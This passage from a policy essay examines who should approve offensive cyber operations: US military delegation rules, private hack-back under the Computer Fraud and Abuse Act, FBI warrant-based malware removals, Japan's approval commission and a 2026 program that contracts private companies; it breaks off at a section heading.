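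The 2018 operation, however, is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. In a 2020 interview with the Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen, Trump confirmed that he had launched the attack. Its date was also known years in advance, so officials had time for a full review. The operation shows that the government was more willing to act in 2018 than in 2016, but not that the secretary or the commander had to decide alone.

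Hunt-forward missions make up most of the record. Rudd counts more than a hundred deployments to over 30 countries in recent years. The missions often lead the command to publish malware samples, which antivirus companies and network owners anywhere can use to find the same intruder. He says this frustrates the military and intelligence operations of authoritarian governments. An intruder whose tool becomes public may have to replace it everywhere.

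Hunt-forward missions support the theory of persistent engagement, since they put American operators in regular contact with adversaries outside American networks. They offer little support for standing authority to act without consent, because the host country has already agreed to them. They also take weeks to arrange, so they are a poor example of decisions that cannot wait for approval from Washington.

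Military campaigns do not settle the matter either. Rudd praises Cyber Command's part in Operation Absolute Resolve, the January 2026 raid in Venezuela in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. But the U.S. president ordered the whole raid, including Cyber Command's part, and he would have made that decision himself under PPD-20 as well.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

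The United States has delegated far more dangerous decisions. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, under secret instructions that set out when they could. He feared that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut him off from his forces. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, and Kenneth Geers, a cybersecurity analyst, compare this arrangement with cyber operations in their 2017 book chapter *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit...*, whose title comes from Eisenhower's instructions.

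Feaver's earlier work on nuclear command describes an "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and that nobody ever uses without it. Predelegation strengthens the first guarantee but weakens the second. A commander who can act without the president can still respond if a missile destroys Washington, but he might also misread a radar screen and start a war.

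Feaver and Geers see some of the same pressures in cyberspace. An attack can arrive with little warning and do its damage before leaders can meet, and an attacker might disable the communications that leaders need to give orders. But the differences count against copying the nuclear arrangement. A defender who sees missiles approaching usually knows who launched them, while the source of a cyberattack may stay hidden for months. A cyberattack is also much less likely to destroy a country, so the president risks less by waiting. Feaver and Geers are therefore more willing to delegate defensive measures in advance than attacks on foreign systems, and they want political leaders to keep tighter control over those attacks.

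Eisenhower's instructions also differ from NSPM-13 in a way that weakens the analogy for supporters of Cyber Command. His commanders could act if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president, which is much closer to the emergency clause in PPD-20. Persistent engagement calls for operations on ordinary days, when the president is available to decide. Its supporters worry mainly about the number of decisions, and the nuclear precedent is little help with that because commanders did not expect to use nuclear weapons routinely.

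The lower stakes of cyber operations, however, favor delegation. Most do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, so a government can tolerate some mistakes by subordinates. It can also learn from those mistakes and narrow the delegation, which Eisenhower could hardly have done after a nuclear mistake. Whether cyber mistakes stay small depends on how well operators can predict the effects of their operations on other people's systems.

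### The strategies of 2026

The second Trump administration has promised more offensive operations but has said little publicly about who will approve them. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13, along with its policies on responding to major cyber incidents and protecting critical infrastructure. The article's four anonymous sources warned that the plans could change. One described an intention to "take off the kid gloves" inside agencies that already have legal authority to hack, which suggests that the administration saw caution as at least as much of an obstacle as missing authority. No results of the review are public.

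Trump released his national strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, on March 6, 2026. In it he pledged to act "swiftly, deliberately, and proactively" against cyber threats and not to limit American responses to cyberspace, according to TechRadar's *American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace*. The document also offers companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. It is seven pages long, according to Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026). In *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the document's tone but considered it more a statement of goals than a strategy, because it did not match resources to the goals. An implementation plan existed but was not public.

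In May, Trump extended the policy to terrorism. Defense One's *Cyberattacks are now part of US counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reported that his new counterterrorism strategy allows offensive cyber operations against groups the administration considers a threat to American interests.

Rudd told senators in April that the March strategy "affords additional operational latitude" for cyber operations, but he did not explain how. A public strategy does not normally transfer legal authority, so he may have meant a classified order that accompanied it, or that superiors now expected to approve more operations. Superiors can drop that expectation without changing a rule, while a formal delegation binds the other agencies until the president or the secretary ends it.

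More authority is useful only if Cyber Command has people to exercise it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* notes that the command has struggled to produce enough forces for its existing missions, and doubts that it can support a war and speed up separate disruption campaigns at the same time. Rudd told senators that his forces meet readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

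The Pentagon's answer is Cyber Command 2.0, a plan the secretary approved in the fall of 2025. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, describes it in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026) as an overhaul of how the military recruits, trains and keeps its cyber operators. The plan replaces generalist careers with specialized ones and lets commanders assemble a team for a particular mission. It changes who carries out operations, not who approves them, but a superior has better reason to delegate to an experienced specialist than to someone on a short tour.

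In a July speech, *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (2026), Sutton also made a case for speed that goes beyond the 2018 arguments. She said that the military can no longer accept an operator spending hours or days working out what an alert means, and must move from "human speed to machine speed". She was talking about defending military networks, where personnel already have standing authority, and she also asked how autonomous defense could protect those networks reliably without creating new risks inside them. Her argument does not by itself justify faster action on foreign computers, where a mistake would affect someone else.

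Sutton's office has also been writing a new cyber strategy, the Pentagon's first since 2023. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported on September 2 that the strategy could be published on September 8, although two of its three sources warned that the date might slip. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an accompanying action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. Officials expected the strategy to make cyber operations part of routine military planning, alongside airstrikes, and to give regional commanders more cyber options.

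The strategy does not seem to have appeared on that date. MeriTalk's *DOD Looks to Scale, Reward Its Top Cyber Talent* covers a speech that Sutton gave on September 10 about pay, training and artificial intelligence, and does not mention a newly published strategy. There was still no public sign of its release by early October, so there is no text to consult on delegation. In her April statement, Sutton said the strategy aimed to give the president and the secretary "a full range of options", but she did not mention moving approval down to Cyber Command.

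Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's most recent public instruction to Cyber Command also stays within the existing rules. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections* reports that in a memo dated September 22, he told the command to use its "existing authorities" to counter foreign cyber threats to American elections, in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security. The public still cannot tell whether those authorities would let Rudd repeat the St. Petersburg operation of eight years ago without asking Hegseth or Trump.

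## The case for letting victims hack back, and the objections

White House review and standing authority both leave the decision with officials. Supporters of hack-back would let the victim decide whether to enter or disrupt the attacker's computers, or hire a firm to do it. A law allowing this would resemble predelegation, since Congress would define the permitted operations once and each victim would judge whether its case fell within them.

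### What American law forbids and permits

The main obstacle to hacking back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from the 1980s. Two of the offenses in 18 U.S.C. § 1030 matter most to a victim. The first is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The second is knowingly sending a program or command that intentionally causes unauthorized damage to such a computer.

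The terms "protected computer" and "damage" are both broad. A protected computer can be almost any machine on the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communication. Damage includes corrupting or deleting data or software, and making a system unavailable to its users. Congress made no exception for criminals' data, so on the plain wording a victim who deletes ransomware from a gang's server causes damage.

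In the hospital case, logging in to the Dutch server to look for the key would be the first offense, and wiping the server would be the second. Looking carries up to a year in prison for a first offender, or up to five years if the motive is commercial advantage, so a security company working for a fee would risk the longer sentence. Causing damage carries up to ten years if it costs others at least $5,000 within a year or affects ten or more computers. The act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so the hospital could share its contractor's liability.

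Congress exempted the lawfully authorized work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not self-defense. Berris (2023), a Congressional Research Service attorney, concludes in the primer *Cybercrime and the Law* that much private hacking back appears to be illegal, although no federal court has resolved the issue. The Justice Department warns victims that entering a computer they do not own may be a crime whatever their motive.

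Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, disagrees. He argued in 2012 that the act never defines authorization, and that a victim has some right to follow its own stolen data onto the thief's machine. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in computer crime, replied that authorization comes from whoever runs the computer, not from whoever owns a file on it. Kerr's reading is easier to apply. Under Baker's reading, anyone with a claim to a document could break into any computer that held a copy.

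The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives victims a clearer but limited right to act. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on another owner's systems with that owner's written consent, regardless of other laws. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) defines the term to include almost any technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, but excludes a measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system or information belonging to someone who has not consented.

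The hospital can therefore run decoys, block traffic and disconnect machines, or give a security company written consent to do so. The word "substantially" leaves some room for measures with slight effects elsewhere. A company that planted a tracking beacon in its files might rely on that word, but it would also have to show that the beacon did not give it unauthorized access to the thief's computer.

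Congress has let the 2015 act lapse twice, once during the shutdown of fall 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, and that the House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035. A third lapse would make companies less sure of their right to monitor systems and share information, but hack-back would remain illegal under the older act. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, as checked on November 11, 2026, lists no amendment to that act since 2020.

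### The advocates' case

Advocates first argue that the government can do little for most victims. The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (U.S. Congress, 2017), the best-known bill to legalize hack-back, states in its findings that the Justice Department prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015. Berris reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 800,944 complaints in 2022, with potential losses above $10 billion.

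Many of those complaints concern fraud that involves no hacking, and the years differ, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a prosecution rate. Prosecutions also leave out some of what the government does, since the police can take down a botnet without putting anyone on trial. But a hospital under attack cannot expect the FBI to act the same night, and Cyber Command does not defend it by default.

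Victims also see an attack before the government does. Google's response to an intrusion in 2009 is the standard example. David Sanger and John Markoff reported in the New York Times in January 2010 that after Google discovered that some of its intellectual property had been stolen, its engineers gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected of being the source. They saw evidence there of attacks on at least 33 other companies. Google alerted American officials, and together they assembled evidence that the people directing the attacks were in mainland China.

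Google found out within weeks that it was one victim among many, which may have helped the others. But the attack did not begin at the computer in Taiwan. If Google had wiped that computer in retaliation, it would have destroyed evidence, and the attackers would probably have lost only a relay. The case therefore supports letting victims look inside computers used in an attack more than it supports letting them wipe those computers. Google also relied on engineers whom few companies could match. American prosecutors have never publicly charged Google over the incident, but other companies cannot infer from this what the law allows.

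The third argument is an analogy with self-defense. American law generally lets people use reasonable force against someone who is attacking them, and gives them a limited right to chase a thief and take back their property. Advocates argue that a company should have no fewer rights when someone attacks it or steals from it over a network.

The self-defense argument works best for an attack still in progress. The right normally ends when the danger does, so it would support cutting off a server that is spreading ransomware, but not breaking into the same server a week later. A person chasing a thief can usually see him, but a company tracing a hacker may find only a hijacked router in its logs. Taking back a stolen file, unlike a stolen bag, may also leave the thief with other copies.

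### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* in October 2017 with Kyrsten Sinema, then a Democratic representative from Arizona. He reintroduced it in June 2019 with 15 cosponsors from both parties. "Technology has outpaced public policy, and our laws need to catch up," he told The Washington Times (2019). The operative clauses of the 2019 bill (U.S. Congress, 2019) match those of the first version, and the main change was a newer statistic in the findings, 165 prosecutions in 2017.

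The mildest provision would have exempted tracking beacons from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act entirely. A beacon had to start on the defender's own computer and leave it only because an intruder copied or removed it. It could report the intruder's location and other identifying data, but it could not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the intruder's computer or intentionally create a back door into it.

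For more aggressive measures, the sponsors offered a defense to prosecution that an accused person could raise at trial. Prosecutors could still bring a case, and the defense applied only to charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the accused remained exposed to charges under state law and other federal laws.

The defense was available to the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion", or to someone acting at the victim's direction, such as a hired security firm. The sponsors did not define "persistent", so a hospital whose files had begun to lock an hour earlier could not be sure it qualified.

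A defender would be allowed to enter the attacker's computer without authorization to gather information for one of three purposes: to identify the criminal for the authorities, to disrupt continued unauthorized activity against the defender's own network, or to monitor the attacker in order to develop better defenses. The second purpose is awkwardly drafted. Read literally, it lets a defender gather information in order to disrupt an attack, but leaves unclear whether the defender may also carry out the disruption on the attacker's machine.

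**Excluded acts.** A defender lost the protection by:

- intentionally destroying information that did not belong to the victim, or making it unusable, on someone else's computer
- recklessly causing physical injury or financial loss
- creating a threat to public health or safety
- intentionally doing more on an intermediary's computer than the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack
- intentionally gaining intrusive or remote access to an intermediary's computer
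- intentionally causing a lasting and damaging disruption to someone's internet connection
- affecting computers that hold national security information, or certain government computers

An "intermediary computer" was one that the attacker used to launch or disguise the attack but neither owned nor primarily controlled, so the hospital could not enter the hijacked routers. It might have been able to enter the Dutch server, since the gang renting it arguably had primary control. It could perhaps have deleted its own stolen files there, but not the other data, because the first exclusion protects only information that does not belong to the victim.

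Under the same definition, the defense would not have covered Google's entry into the Taiwanese computer, the advocates' favorite example, if the attackers had hijacked that computer from an innocent owner. A victim often cannot tell whether a machine belongs to the attacker without looking inside it.

Before acting, a defender had to notify the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, which the FBI leads, and wait for the FBI to acknowledge receipt. The notice had to describe the breach, the target, and the defender's plans for preserving evidence and protecting intermediaries. The text gave the FBI no express power to refuse, although Berris calls this step "pre-approval". It also set no deadline for the acknowledgment, so the FBI could in practice have delayed an operation by not replying.

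**Voluntary review.** For two years, defenders could also submit a plan early and ask the FBI and other agencies whether it complied with the law and how to improve it. The FBI could prioritize requests according to its resources.

The defense would not have stopped an American targeted by a hack-back from suing for damages. Under the existing act, however, most civil claims require losses of at least $5,000 in a year, unless the harm involves something like injury, medical care or public safety. A household with a broken router would rarely reach that figure alone. On foreign law, Congress would only have advised defenders to use "extreme caution".

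The remaining provisions would have required the Justice Department to report to Congress each year on computer crime and the notices it received, and to update its manual for prosecutors. The protection from prosecution would have expired after two years, so Congress would have had some evidence before deciding whether to renew it.

That test never took place. LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019) records that the second version died in committee.

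### Retaliation

A victim that hacks back may provoke a worse attack. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026), a law firm's alert about President Trump's August memorandum, cites the FBI's operation against Flax Typhoon, a hacking group based in China. The hackers responded with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic until it stops working. They gave up only when they learned that their target was the FBI, and a hospital could not count on the same reaction.

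Advocates reply that nobody would have to hack back, and that a company under attack can judge for itself whether the risk is worthwhile. But the risk also falls on third parties, as the collapse of Blue Security in 2006 showed.

Blue Security was an Israeli company that fought spam. Its roughly half a million subscribers installed a program called Blue Frog. When they reported a spam message, their computers sent complaints to the website that the message advertised. The program did not break into anything, but complaints from enough subscribers could overwhelm a site, and critics regarded that as an attack. The company claimed that several of the world's largest spammers had agreed to stop emailing its members.

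In May 2006 a spammer retaliated against Blue Security. The company's subscribers received threatening emails, and a flood of traffic took its website offline. Blue Security pointed its web address to a blog hosted by another company, Six Apart. The traffic then took down Six Apart's blogging services, which many other people used, for hours. Two weeks after the attacks began, Blue Security closed its service. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, told Brian Krebs of the Washington Post that continuing would have meant a cyberwar the company had no authority to start.

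Six Apart's customers had not agreed to the risk that Blue Security took, so the victim's consent is not enough to justify hacking back. The spammers retaliated because Blue Security's measure hurt their business, as any useful hack-back would. This suggests that keeping a measure mild or lawful does not prevent retaliation.

One failure from 2006 doesn't show how often this happens. Companies that hacked back without consequences had good reason to keep quiet, so the public record probably overstates the danger. Large firms can also buy much better protection against floods of traffic than Blue Security had. But ransomware gangs can retaliate in other ways, such as publishing a hospital's stolen patient records.

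### Interference with investigations

A company that disrupts a server may ruin an investigation it knows nothing about, such as one where detectives are waiting for a gang's leader to log in from home. It may also alter evidence that prosecutors need.

The 2017 bill would have required companies to notify the FBI before hacking back. This was a reasonable step, since the task force could have compared the proposed target with open investigations. But the FBI could only have acknowledged the notice and asked the company to hold off, and explaining why might have meant revealing a secret. In 2016, during Operation Glowing Symphony, agencies whose staff had security clearances and that answered to the same president still needed weeks to settle a similar conflict. A private company would have known less than those agencies, and the bill did not require it to wait.

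Hacking back could also create problems with evidence, even if everybody cooperates. Crowell & Moring warns that when a company's operation leads to an indictment, defense lawyers may demand its code and methods and question its staff in court. The firm is discussing companies that work for the government, for whom the question remains open. A victim that acted alone and then wanted the attacker prosecuted might face similar demands, and would also have to explain how it had handled the server without officials present. Some companies might prefer to disrupt the gang without helping to convict anyone.

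### Foreign criminal law

Congress can change what American prosecutors may charge, but a victim who hacks into a computer in the Netherlands could still break Dutch law. According to the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), most countries criminalize unauthorized access to computers on their territory, wherever the hacker is, and even a contract with the US government gives a company no immunity abroad. A victim without such a contract would have no immunity either.

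An advocate can answer that foreign prosecutors have little reason to pursue a hospital for disabling a criminal's server. That may often be true, and the public record of the Google case shows no prosecution in Taiwan. But an employee who took part would have to consider the risk before every trip abroad, and foreign courts can reach a multinational company's overseas offices and staff. Prosecutors might also be less tolerant if the operation damaged a local business or exposed one of their investigations.

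Second, other governments could copy the exemption. If the United States shields its companies when they enter foreign servers, China or Russia could do the same for theirs and define "attacker" as they like. American companies would then face intrusions that the hackers' own governments had declared lawful. Michael Daniel's warning about precedent was about Cyber Command, but it applies more strongly to private firms because a government has less control over them than over its own military.

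Agreements between friendly governments could reduce both problems, for example by letting approved companies from one country act in another. None of the hack-back bills created such agreements, and negotiating them would bring governments back into a decision that advocates want to leave to victims.

### Unequal capacity

The companies best able to hack back are usually those that need it least. Google has skilled engineers and lawyers, but a rural hospital may have one or two people maintaining its entire network, and they will be busy restoring it during an attack.

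Advocates answer that small victims can hire specialists, which is why the 2017 bill covered acts "at the direction of" a defender. This would help victims that could pay, but it would also create an industry whose income depended on recommending counterattacks and whose customers could not easily judge the advice. The sponsors wrote in their findings that only "qualified defenders" should use these techniques, but the bill's operative clauses required no license, examination or insurance. Congress could add all three, but that would make the service more expensive for small victims.

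Most victims would gain more from ordinary precautions. The sponsors acknowledged that training, strong passwords and routine updates could prevent many attacks. Hacking back also cannot restore a hospital's files unless the attackers left the decryption key on a server the defender can reach.

The objections about retaliation, lost evidence and foreign damage claims are most serious when a victim disrupts a machine. They apply only weakly to a beacon inside a stolen file, and a small company can use a beacon without employing hackers. The beacon clause was therefore the easiest part of the bill to defend, although foreign law might still forbid beacons.

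### The 2021 study bill and letters of marque

Later proposals gave the government more control. In 2021 Senators Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the Study on Cyber-Attack Response Options Act. Berris reports that it would have required the Department of Homeland Security to study the benefits and risks of letting companies take "proportional actions in response to an unlawful network breach", with a federal agency overseeing and regulating those actions. The bill asked only for a study, which would have addressed the lack of evidence on both sides, but it did not become law.

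In 2025 some members of Congress turned to a much older idea, the letter of marque. This was a government commission that allowed a private ship to capture enemy vessels, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant one. The holder, known as a privateer, usually posted a bond that he would forfeit if he broke his instructions. He could profit from a captured ship only after a prize court ruled the capture lawful. Most European powers renounced privateering in the 1856 Declaration of Paris. The United States never joined the declaration, but it has issued no letters since the War of 1812.

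In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. It would have let the president commission private parties to seize, outside the United States, the people and property of criminal enterprises involved in cybercrime. The commissioned parties would have had to post a security bond. Other bills that year proposed letters of marque against drug cartels.

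Privateering had safeguards that the Graves bill lacked. The government chose the privateers, they posted bonds against misconduct, and a court reviewed their captures. Supporters can fairly point out that this was more control than the bill's requirement to notify the FBI.

The comparison with privateering is weakest at the prize court. A captured ship had a flag and papers, and it stayed in harbor while the judge examined it. A company that has disabled a server can show a court only its own logs and copies, and the server's owner may be an innocent person abroad who never learns of the case. Privateers were also paid from what they captured. If companies could keep a share of recovered cryptocurrency, they would have reason to pursue the richest gangs and ignore a poorer one that had attacked a hospital.

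Schweikert's bill would also have gone far beyond hack-back, since it covered the seizure of people and was not limited to victims responding to their own attackers. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) describes Trump's August program in its headline summary as a revival of "privateering for the digital age". But the program gives companies contracts instead of letters of marque, and officials must approve every operation.

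## Approving operations one by one: US courts, Japan's commission and the 2026 company program

A hospital that hacks back decides for itself whether the operation is justified, and a defense secretary with delegated authority largely does the same. Other systems require whoever wants to act to first convince someone else that the particular operation is justified. American judges decide this for the FBI, and Japan has created a commission to decide it for its police and armed forces. In President Trump's August 2026 program for companies, two officials decide, but they come from the same departments that hire the companies.

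### Warrants to clean infected computers

The FBI usually relies on a search warrant to change a victim's computer. Federal magistrate judges can normally approve searches only in their own districts, so a single warrant is of little use against malware spread across the country. The 2016 change to Rule 41 created two exceptions, one for cases where a suspect has used technology to hide a computer's location and one for investigations of computer damage where the damaged machines are in five or more districts. In either case, one judge can approve remote searches of all the computers involved.

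The government still has to show probable cause and describe what its agents will search and take. It must also make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, but can do so after the search. The rule allows agents to "seize or copy" information, and the Justice Department treats deleting malware as seizing it.

The department first used this method on a large scale in the 2021 web shell case. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organizations run on their own servers. Microsoft released fixes on March 2, but installing them did not remove existing web shells. In April, hundreds of American servers still had shells from one hacking group, and a federal court in Texas approved the FBI's plan to delete them. Agents connected to each shell with its password, copied it as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete it. They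 did not fix the underlying flaws or look for other malware. The FBI began contacting the owners around the time the department announced the operation on April 13.

The second case involved Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese government. The group had hijacked hundreds of American home and small-office routers, mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates, and used them to hide its intrusions into critical infrastructure. In December 2023, after testing its commands on the same models, the FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled the botnet. The Justice Department announced the operation on January 31, 2024. An owner could undo the block by restarting the router, but the router could then be reinfected.

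In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The operation built on work by French police and Sekoia, a French security company. Sekoia had turned an abandoned internet address into a sinkhole and found that the malware would accept a command to delete itself. Other governments could then decide whether to use the command on computers in their own territory. The FBI obtained nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025.

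In each case, the FBI changed machines whose owners had done nothing wrong and had not given permission. The Justice Department could reasonably argue that it had no practical way to ask them all first, and that the infected machines endangered other people. The judges approved only small changes, which reduced the chance of breaking something but limited the benefit. Patching the Exchange servers too would have protected them better, but a faulty patch might have cut off a company's email.

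A judge reviewing one of these applications hears only from the government, not from router owners, and has little means of checking the FBI's claim that a command is safe. According to Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers*, a legal commentary on the August program, American courts probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve effective operations. The point about expertise is stronger than the one about speed, because a judge can approve an urgent warrant by telephone, and the public record does not suggest that the courts caused the delay in these three cases. Finding and testing a command that the malware would obey takes time whoever approves the operation.

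The greater limitation is geographical. All three operations changed computers in the United States, and an American warrant cannot make entering a server in the Netherlands legal under Dutch law. In the hospital case, the FBI could use a warrant to clean the hijacked American routers, but it would need Dutch help to shut down the server controlling them.

The FBI expects to do more of this work. Mondaq's *Declassified*, a summary of the cyber strategy the bureau published on September 9, 2026, describes a program to develop remote tools for collecting information and disrupting attackers under court authorization. The FBI plans to use them when ordinary investigative methods are not enough.

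Companies have also gone to court on their own. In 2020 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Virginia to authorize action against TrickBot, a botnet that criminals rented to attack other networks. In January 2026 Google said it had used court approval and technical measures to take down a network of hijacked devices that hackers used to disguise their traffic. In such civil cases, the company typically asks the judge to order hosting firms and domain registries to cut off the criminals. The company does not need to break into any computers, but the order works only on businesses that the court can reach or that choose to cooperate.

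### Japan's commission

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defense legislation in May 2025 that authorizes the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to enter and neutralize a server used in an attack, including one abroad.

Japan's police have the main role. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers who may act when they find software or traffic connected with an attack and serious harm to people or property is likely unless someone intervenes urgently. They can order the server's administrator to remove the malicious program, or connect to the server and remove it themselves. If an attack from abroad is especially sophisticated and organized and threatens important systems, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act jointly with the police. The military can also protect its own computers and those of American forces in Japan.

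Japanese officers must normally get prior approval from an independent five-member commission, appointed by the prime minister with the consent of both houses of parliament. They must also consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad. This is closer to an external check than anything in PPD-20 or the public accounts of NSPM-13, under which every reviewer worked for the president. The commission also supervises the government's analysis of internet traffic for signs of attacks, so it should learn the technical side of the work better than a magistrate who sees one application a year.

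When there is no time to get approval, officers can act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission can review what they did, but only once the server is offline. This exception could become the usual route, because the police are allowed to neutralize a server only when the need is urgent. But officers might watch a botnet for weeks before it becomes dangerous, and could seek approval during that time. The share of operations reported to the commission only afterwards would be a useful measure of the system.

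The government scheduled the neutralization powers to begin on October 1, 2026, and the main traffic analysis powers to follow in 2027. In the hospital case, Japanese law would let Japanese officers disable the Dutch server that night if they judged that waiting for the commission would take too long. But they would not have the Netherlands' consent, which neither the commission nor Japan's foreign minister could give.

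### Two directors and a written approval

President Trump signed the memorandum on August 12, 2026. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, cites more than $20.8 billion in losses that American consumers reported in 2025. The administration blames "outdated frameworks" and poor coordination for letting criminal networks thrive. Its remedy is to add private companies' skill and numbers to federal law enforcement.

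The program belongs to the National Coordination Center. According to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*, the center had mainly coordinated the Homeland Security Task Forces, which Trump created in a January 2025 order on immigration enforcement. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security each appoint one of the program's two executive directors.

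Trump delegated the power to approve operations to these directors, but the delegation doesn't make clear whether both must approve each one. Each director may approve operations conducted "by personnel of their respective departments", after coordinating with the other. Coordinating could mean only consulting, which would let one director go ahead over the other's objection. The separate requirement for written approval covers every "cyber operations package" and reads more naturally as requiring both directors to agree. The operating procedures could settle the question.

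The White House did not define a package, and this omission matters more than the wording about coordination. A package could cover one server for one evening, or all the servers a gang uses over the next three months, including those it has not yet rented. Under the broader kind, a company would choose individual targets within limits that officials had set earlier, which amounts to predelegated authority. The public text does not rule this out, although a company would still need directions specific enough to follow.

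Neither director may approve an operation likely to have "Critical Outcomes", the White House's term for deaths, serious injuries and uses of force. This exclusion is much narrower than PPD-20's list of significant consequences, which also covered economic damage, harm to foreign policy and retaliation. Under the August program, two officials could therefore approve an operation that destroyed a foreign hosting company's business or angered an allied government, as long as it was unlikely to cause death or serious injury and did not amount to force. Other departments might object during the review, but the decision does not automatically go to the president.

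The program also has no public equivalent of the emergency clause in PPD-20 or Japan's exception. A company that sees the hospital's files being locked must wait for written approval, and the White House set no deadline for giving it. The National Coordination Center must use automation to streamline the program where appropriate, which might speed up the paperwork, but the directors' review is still required.

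### Which groups count as criminals

The program covers "foreign Cyber-Enabled Transnational Criminal Organizations". The definition includes any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests, so a group need not be large or operate in several countries. It excludes groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under such a government's direction.

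The directors must assume that a foreign group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" establishes it. If analysts think a ransomware gang probably works for Russian intelligence but cannot prove it, the gang remains an eligible target. A gang that sometimes takes orders from an intelligence service and otherwise steals for itself is also eligible, because no government wholly operates it.

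This presumption makes the program easier to run. Ransomware gangs rarely disclose ties to the local security service, and a director who had to prove a gang's independence from the state would approve very little. But mistakes under the presumption will mostly be to treat a government's hackers as ordinary criminals. A foreign government might respond very differently to an operation against its own agents than to one against thieves, and the White House did not require the directors to give more weight to a suspicion of state involvement when an error would be more dangerous. The directors could still do so, because the presumption determines only whether a group is eligible and does not require them to approve anything.

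The presumption also does not apply to who owns a computer. In the hospital case, officials could assume that an unidentified foreign gang was independent of any state, but they would still need evidence that the gang was foreign and controlled the Dutch server. If the server's renter turned out to be an American teenager, the program would not cover him.

### What companies must do, and when they must stop

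A company must sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security and pass vetting of its staff, facilities and record in cyber operations. The White House wants small specialist firms as well as large ones. The directors must reconsider each company's participation at least once a year.

The departments may, but need not, require a bond or escrow deposit of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. That amount would be a minor burden for Google but a serious obstacle for a firm with 15 employees, so a flat minimum is poorly suited to a program meant to include both. The White House did not say that forfeited money would go to people whose computers the company had damaged.

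If a company discovers that an operation has gone beyond its approved limits, it must stop, limit the harm to the privacy of anyone affected, and notify the National Coordination Center at once. The memorandum's examples all have a US connection: accidentally targeting a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that a US person controls. Hitting a foreign bystander's device, such as a Brazilian family's router, would also trigger the duty if the approved package did not include it. Protection for foreign bystanders therefore depends on how precisely officials describe the target.

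Combined with the bond, this duty may discourage companies from looking closely for their own mistakes, because a company that reports one may be admitting a breach that costs it $1 million. The departments could correct this in their contracts by taking the bond only for concealed or reckless violations and by giving the center direct access to companies' logs.

Companies must also immediately report any imminent cyberattack on American critical infrastructure and any reasonable belief that an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome.

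Before approving any operation, the directors must check for conflicts with federal law enforcement, the intelligence agencies, and the departments of State, Treasury, War and Justice, a process officials call deconfliction. This check addresses the complaint that a private victim cannot know whether detectives are already inside a server, because someone with access to that information will look. But the memorandum's public text does not specify which agency prevails if the CIA wants to keep reading a gang's messages and the Justice Department wants to shut the gang down. During Operation Glowing Symphony, unresolved objections went to the defense secretary. The August program's rules for such disputes may be in its classified annex, which governs the workflow and target selection.

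Some operations will need approval from a judge as well as the directors. The Justice Department must make sure the government has any necessary court authorization before an operation that is directed at an American or otherwise raises constitutional or legal obligations. If a company proposed deleting malware from the hijacked routers in the United States, the department would probably need the same kind of warrant it used against Volt Typhoon.

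### Why the program is not hack-back

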